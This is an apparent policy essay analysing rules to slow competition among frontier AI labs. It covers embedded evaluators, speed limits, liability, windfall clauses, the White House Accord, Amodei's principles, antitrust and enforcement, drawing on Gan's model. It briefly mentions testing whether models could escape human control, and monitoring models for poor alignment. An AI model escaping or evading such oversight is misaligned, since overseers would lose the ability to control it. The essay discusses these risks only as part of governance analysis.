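The main proposal for letting outsiders see inside labs is the embedded evaluator, an independent expert who works at a lab with access similar to an employee's. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* mentions METR as an example and suggests that evaluators could shorten or remove the lag before rivals learn about unreleased models. Labs could then keep a slower pace in more situations. A lab might want evaluators for selfish reasons, because its rivals would be more willing to slow down if they could see that it had slowed down too.

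So far, Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit embedded evaluators. In November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators, and that the White House accord had recommended similar steps for the whole industry. Google, Meta and xAI signed the accord, but its recommendation is voluntary, so signing commits them to less than a promise would.

A rival deciding whether to slow down would want an estimate like METR's of how much faster work at Anthropic had become, but would find it hard to rely on one when the lab had redacted most of the best evidence. The weaknesses that METR and Redwood Research found in OpenAI's internal systems matter for safety, but competitors can't use them to judge how fast the company is moving.

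To support a slower pace, evaluators would have to measure speed as well as safety, for instance by tracking when large training runs start and how much computing power goes to capability research. They would also have to report to other labs within days or weeks, without letting a lab remove figures that showed it had sped up. And they would need access to every lab near the frontier, because one uninspected lab that kept racing could put everyone above the safety threshold.

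Rivals would also need a specific limit to check. Most lab statements about pacing don't include a number. Anthropic's 14-day rule for new frontier models is an exception, since an evaluator could check it against the company's records. No comparable limit yet covers all the leading labs.

Evaluators can report a violation, but without an outside rule, the other labs' main response is to speed up too, which adds to the danger they wanted to avoid. A binding limit could penalise only the lab that broke it.

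## Which rules would make competitors share the cost of caution?

Competing labs have three reasons not to slow down. Each considers only part of the risk it creates, each would be less likely to win the prize if it slowed down, and each suspects that the others would cheat on an agreement. Most rules address only one of these reasons, so even a strict rule may not slow anyone down.

### A common speed limit

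A rule that applies to every lab slows them all equally, so none has to give up market position to make its rivals safer. In Gan's model, the rule that is best for the labs lengthens the takeoff period to 69 months and leaves a 6 percent probability of catastrophe.

At first, such a rule would be close to a ban. It lets each lab put 0.06 percent of its computing power into capability research, about an 800th of what racing labs use. But computing power keeps growing, so by month 69 that share amounts to more computing power than the lab had in total at the start.

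If the rule can delay the second milestone by at most a year, the probability of catastrophe is 47 percent, the same as when a single lab cuts its research share to 7.7 percent. The first year of delay removes 28 percentage points of risk, and the other 39 months under the stricter rule remove 41. In Gan's slower takeoff scenario, which lasts 36 months at full speed, a common rule lowers the risk to 4 percent, or to 43 percent if the delay can't exceed a year.

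### Safety requirements, liability and subsidies

A government could instead require every lab to do more safety work. This solves the problem in the example of three labs and a safeguard, where each lab wanted the others to buy the safeguard and none did. A requirement costs every lab the same, so none falls behind by meeting it. It does less to limit speed, because labs that feel safer race faster, which in Gan's model cancels part of the safety gain.

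Liability makes a lab account for more of the hazard it adds, but labs would still compete for the prize. By Gan's formulas, liability could slow them to the common rule's pace only if each lab accounted for losses about 11 times as large as the whole industry's own losses in a catastrophe. The public's losses could easily be that large.

But a lab can't pay more than it owns. A company worth 1 trillion dollars that causes 5 trillion dollars of damage can pay at most a fifth of it before going bankrupt, and after an extinction nobody would be left to bring a claim. A government could charge labs for their hazard in advance, or make them buy insurance, but both require an estimate of the hazard, which nobody has measured. Liability is probably most useful for accidents on the scale of the Hugging Face attack, where the victims survive and can prove what happened.

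In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes and agrees with, Amodei says that obeying an AI law shouldn't protect a company from liability if it failed to take reasonable care, but that liability without regulation isn't enough to ensure safety.

Subsidies are the most direct way to share the cost of research. In the best-shot example, no lab would pay 20 alone to develop a method that saved every lab 18. If the three labs each paid a third of the 20 into a common fund, each would come out about 11 ahead. A levy on frontier labs could pay for such a fund, provided the results went to all of them. However, making research cheaper would not stop the labs from racing each other.

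### Sharing the prize

A windfall clause is a company's promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits it makes. Its usual purpose is to spread the benefits of AI, but it could also slow the race by making it less valuable to win.

In Gan's model, the prize is half of everything the industry could win. If a windfall clause gave two thirds of the prize to the public, the prize would fall to a quarter of what the industry could win, and a racing lab's hurdle would drop from 8.3 to 4.5 percent a month. Labs would cut their research share to about 8 percent, and the catastrophe probability would be 49 percent. That is nearly as low as under a common rule with a delay of at most a year, without anyone having to limit the labs' speed.

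The labs could also divide part of the prize among themselves. Sharing half of it equally would have the same effect as giving two thirds away, because each lab would then have more to lose in a catastrophe and so more reason to be careful. In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, sharing the prize would lower enmity, since a team minds a rival's victory less if it gets some of the winnings. With a lead of 0.3, cutting enmity from 0.5 to 0.25 would let the leader be completely safe.

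These results treat the prize as money that can be counted and shared, but much of what a leading lab wins may be influence, loyal customers or a head start on the next technology. A company could also spend its winnings on growth before they appeared as profit, or break its promise to share them once it was powerful enough. A tax on exceptional profits wouldn't depend on the company keeping its promise, though a powerful enough company might resist the tax too.

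Whether it is better to remove the contest for the prize or to make labs count their hazard depends on how dangerous AI is. With a full-speed risk of 75 percent, removing the contest helps more. When Gan sets the full-speed risk at 25 percent, making labs count their hazard helps more, lowering the risk to about 8 percent, compared with about 10 percent from removing the contest.

### Fewer labs, or no secrets between them

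With two labs instead of three, the model's catastrophe probability falls from 75 to 53 percent, because each lab takes more of the hazard into account and has fewer rivals to beat. A single lab would choose the same pace as under a common rule, but it could also charge what it liked, and customers would have no competitor to turn to for something better. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a 30 November essay by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, lists choice and protection against concentrated power among the benefits of competition. Gan's model leaves out the separate danger of one company controlling a technology that might outperform people at nearly everything.

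Open publication has the opposite effect on concentration. In Gan's model, labs that immediately publish their capability findings slow to the pace a common rule would set, partly because none of them can get ahead. The other reason is that they share one frontier, so each lab's research raises the whole industry's hazard in proportion to the time it saves. Each lab therefore weighs the full hazard against the full gain in time. Real labs might slow further, because they could save money by waiting for others to make discoveries.

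Actual releases would fall short of this. A lab that published everything three months late would keep a lead of up to three months, which in Gan's contest raises its chance of winning from 33 to about 39 percent. Labs could also keep their best research private. Foreign labs, which Gan leaves out, could read whatever was published, and so could people who want to use AI for attacks. Publication therefore suits cases where every serious competitor publishes and the findings aren't dangerous in themselves, but neither condition seems likely to hold for the most capable models.

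The table collects the results. The figures come from Gan's paper or follow from his formulas, and every row assumes that nobody cheats.

| Rule | What it acts on | Catastrophe probability | Length of the takeoff period |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 75% | 18 months |
| Common rule | Uncounted hazard and the contest | 6% | 69 months |
| Common rule, delay of at most a year | Uncounted hazard and the contest | 47% | 30 months |
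| A quarter of computing power goes to safety | Neither | 54% | 16 months |
| Labs count all the hazard they add | Uncounted hazard | 33% | 37 months |
| Safety research becomes twice as productive | Neither | 44% | 15 months |
| Windfall clause takes two thirds of the prize | Half of the contest | 49% | 29 months |
| Two labs instead of three | Part of both | 53% | 28 months |
| Immediate publication of capability findings | Uncounted hazard and the contest | 6% | 69 months |

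### The White House Accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to Gan, it has four layers:

- internal controls that monitor each company's models for dangerous capabilities and poor alignment
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
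- an independent board committee that oversees the results

The companies say they are "committed to doing this", but the accord is voluntary, sets no penalties, and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. They add that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

Gan concludes that the accord wouldn't slow the race in his model, because each lab would still gain as much from speed. Turning the four layers into law would make them binding but leave each lab free to choose its speed. The audits could lower risk by making labs do more or better safety work. They could also reassure competitors, but the companies don't have to publish the results, so a rival may never learn what an auditor found.

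President Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Amodei signed the accord but writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

### Amodei's plan and his five principles

In June 2026, Amodei asked for mandatory tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, escape human control, or automate AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He didn't rule out tougher regulation later if the threat grew.

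Amodei's September plan added limits on the pace of AI development. Besides the embedded evaluators that Anthropic promised to admit, it called for coordination among companies in democratic countries and with authoritarian governments. The companies would agree on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", but Amodei gave no figure for the limits. He wrote that some of this coordination was "legally challenging" and would need the government's support.

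The November essay is closer to draft legislation. Its five principles would apply to companies whose models are at or near the frontier. The table lists the principles as Mynavi News describes them, with the reason for racing that each would mainly address.

| Principle | What the law would require | What it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment before release, and also when a lab starts training a new frontier model or using it internally. Labs would disclose serious incidents. | Uncounted hazard |
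| Testing and audits | Tests by a government body or an approved third party. Authorities could stop a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to society was unacceptable. | Uncounted hazard |
| Embedded evaluators | Access similar to an employee's | Fear of cheating |
| Waiting period | About 60 to 90 days before a lab uses a much more capable model to improve the next one. An agency could extend the wait. | The contest |
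| Standards that rise with capability | Authorities could stop the training or use of a model without the safeguards its capabilities call for. | Uncounted hazard and part of the contest |

The waiting period comes closest to a common speed limit because it would delay every lab equally. Its total length would depend on the number of new models. With six more generations, as Häggström assumes for Claude, the waits would add up to 12 to 18 months, though the actual delay would again be shorter. If that delay still came to a year for every lab, it would match the delay in Gan's one-year rule.

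Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, calls the proposed waits "too fast". He says nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from speeding up dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). His objection is fair if the work between waits keeps getting faster, because a fixed wait limits how often a lab can take a step but not how big each step is.

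Under standards that rise with capability, safety work would help a lab win. If one lab met a standard six months before its two rivals and could continue while they had to stop, its chance at the prize in Gan's contest would rise to 44 percent. But the advantage would go to the lab that passed the official tests first, which would be the safest lab only if the tests were good.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that judging models case by case is bound to fail, because nobody knows how to determine reliably what dangers a model will pose, Common Dreams reports. They say companies might then "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Mowshowitz supports testing and audits, but he also asks how they would constrain the major labs, which already test their models before release.

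One argument for fixed limits, such as a 90-day wait, is that an inspector can check whether a lab complied without judging what the model might do. But a fixed limit also holds back a safe model as long as a dangerous one.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal policy organisation, likes many of Amodei's proposals but doesn't believe Anthropic will fight for them. He says the company has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block a model only when it threatened imminent catastrophe. Amodei now says federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", according to Lotz, and he has promised to make passing the five principles one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests testing this by writing the bill the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

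### OpenAI, Congress and Plan A

OpenAI has put more weight on common standards. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September, proposes national and international standards that complement one another, with shared measurements and rules for reporting incidents. OpenAI wants the United States to lead. Shared measurements would make it easier to tell whether labs were keeping to a limit, but they wouldn't set one.

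In their November essay, Altman and Brockman also propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argue that even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond our control if it is far beyond our understanding, according to The Business Times' *Beyond our control*. Unlike a speed limit, a ceiling on capability would still let labs race to reach it, but they would have nothing to win beyond it. The proposal doesn't bind anyone yet because it includes neither a number nor a means of enforcement.

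The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, goes further than either company. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations were in place. Outlawing the most valuable model would remove much of the prize that labs compete for and much of the hazard, but also any benefits that only such a model could bring.

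The prospects for legislation improved in November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. They have at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Later that month, leading Democrats called for new restrictions after reports of safety alarms inside the labs (Mills, 2026, *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*). But they haven't agreed on a bill or on who would write one. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker of the House in January, hasn't ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders oppose one to protect their own powers.

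The president is a bigger obstacle. AP reports that Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry, which he considers critical to global competition and the stock market. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. States may act sooner, so it matters whether a federal law would override state laws. A single state can't easily set a common rule for the whole industry, but a state with a large market or many labs could come close.

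Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, covers the most competitors, because the American and Chinese governments would slow down together and verify each other's compliance. This would address all three reasons for racing. Both countries would consider dangers that a single company ignores, neither would fall behind, and verification would reduce each side's fear that the other is cheating.

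It would also be by far the longest delay. By the earlier comparison of lives, if AI would eventually prevent every death, a ten-year delay is worth it only if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least about 7.6 percentage points. Greenblatt's estimates put the least and most cautious plans 68 points apart, which makes the delay easily worth it. It can't be worth it for someone who puts the full-speed risk at 5 percent and counts only people alive today, because even removing all of that risk would be too small a reduction.

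### Antitrust law and established companies

Antitrust law makes it risky for the leading labs to agree among themselves to delay better models, because a court could see the agreement as competitors withholding products from customers. American law is more lenient towards some forms of cooperation. Gan cites Justice Department guidance under which qualifying joint research ventures and standard-setting fall under a "rule of reason", so a court weighs an arrangement's benefits against its harm to competition instead of condemning it outright.

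The guidance gives labs some room to write safety standards together, but it is less clear how far it would protect an agreement on the pace of research. Gan cites the law firm Crowell & Moring, which says that even the accord's promise that companies will "meet regularly to establish standards" may raise antitrust concerns. He thinks the law could distinguish agreements on safety and research speed from agreements on prices or output. His model doesn't show that an antitrust exemption would be harmless, because it doesn't include prices or customer demand.

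A limit imposed by Congress would largely avoid the antitrust problem, since labs would be obeying a law instead of making a deal. Sharing the prize raises the same problem, because competitors who agreed to divide their profits would look much like a cartel. A tax or a windfall clause that benefits the public is legally safer, but it has to take more of the prize to have the same effect.

Another worry is that established companies would use the rules to keep others out. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who argues that regulating labs that can afford large legal teams lets those labs write the rules and shut out newcomers. Amodei's principles would exempt companies far from the frontier, so most start-ups would pay nothing. A start-up that caught up would face the full expense just as it became a serious competitor.

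A rule that lets every lab use the same share of its computing power for research keeps the biggest lab ahead. A legal ceiling on capability that rises over time instead makes the leader wait while smaller labs catch up, as in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. A leading lab's support for a rising ceiling would therefore be better evidence of good faith than its support for equal shares.

Le Pogam also complains that Amodei, who writes at length about aligning AI, never discusses aligning the officials who could switch it off. Officials could abuse the power to halt a company's training, for instance by using it against a lab that has offended the government. Mynavi News reports that Amodei wants officials to follow clear procedures before they use this power. Requiring them to publish their reasons and letting labs appeal to a court would also help, though an unsafe training run might continue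 during the appeal.

### Labs and countries outside the rule

According to Scientific American, Noah Giansiracusa sees "zero chance" of a slowdown. He attributes this to Elon Musk, who he thinks would never slow down, rather than to China. That is a strong objection to a voluntary agreement, but it carries little weight against a law because a law doesn't need Musk's consent.

A rule that missed one lab would still lower the risk of catastrophe. Suppose two of Gan's three labs follow the 7.7 percent limit and the third stays at 50 percent. The probability of catastrophe is then about 59 percent, compared with 47 percent if all three comply and 75 percent if none does. But the lab outside the rule would have a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, so the two that complied would probably not tolerate the arrangement for long.

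Foreign labs are harder to regulate, because an American law could bind every American lab and still leave Chinese ones free. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, describes a slowdown as an extremely complex form of arms control. It quotes Anthropic's view that a slowdown would require agreement among "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries".

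Amodei opposes stopping altogether, partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. He wants to slow China by other means while American labs pace themselves, and he supports three bills that would tighten export controls on chips and related technology. In early December, Congress was negotiating whether to include them in a defence bill that had to pass before the end of the year. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes, and large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

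If export controls slow progress abroad, they would make an American limit safer, but they could also make China less willing to cooperate on one. Amodei wants both export controls and cooperation, and praises the White House for arranging a hotline with China to report AI incidents. A hotline helps after an accident but doesn't slow anyone's AI development.

The US Treasury's objection that China won't pause is an American prediction, so we can't infer from it what terms the Chinese government would accept. The prediction can also help make itself true. If each government refuses to slow down because it expects the other to refuse, neither learns whether the other would have agreed.

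### How large would the penalties have to be?

A common rule changes what labs choose only if no lab gains by breaking it. Suppose all three of Gan's labs agree to the one-year limit and one secretly goes back to 50 percent research. It finishes 12 months before its rivals. Its expected value rises by about 7 percent, even after allowing for the extra danger, while each rival's falls by about 35 percent.

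Ordinary fines can deter a lab from cheating for a 7 percent gain. If inspectors caught every cheat, the fine would have to be a little more than 7 percent of the lab's expected payoff from complying. If they caught one in four, it would have to be more than a quarter of that payoff.

The 69-month rule is much harder to enforce, because a lab that cheats can get far ahead of rivals that are barely moving. By Gan's formulas, a lab that secretly raised its research share from 0.06 to 3.1 percent would finish 32 months early and increase its expected value by about 70 percent. Even if the penalty took everything the lab had, inspectors would need to catch more than two in five cheating labs to make cheating less attractive than complying. This stricter rule would remove far more risk if labs complied, but ensuring that they did would require much better inspection.

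The power to stop a training run may deter cheating better than a fine, because it removes the head start that a cheating lab wants. It works only if officials discover the violation in time. They would need to know how much computing power each lab has and what the lab uses it for, and embedded evaluators could supply part of that information. Checking how a lab uses its chips is harder than counting them, because a lab that wanted to break a limit on research could describe capability work as safety work, and an inspector would have to understand the research to object.
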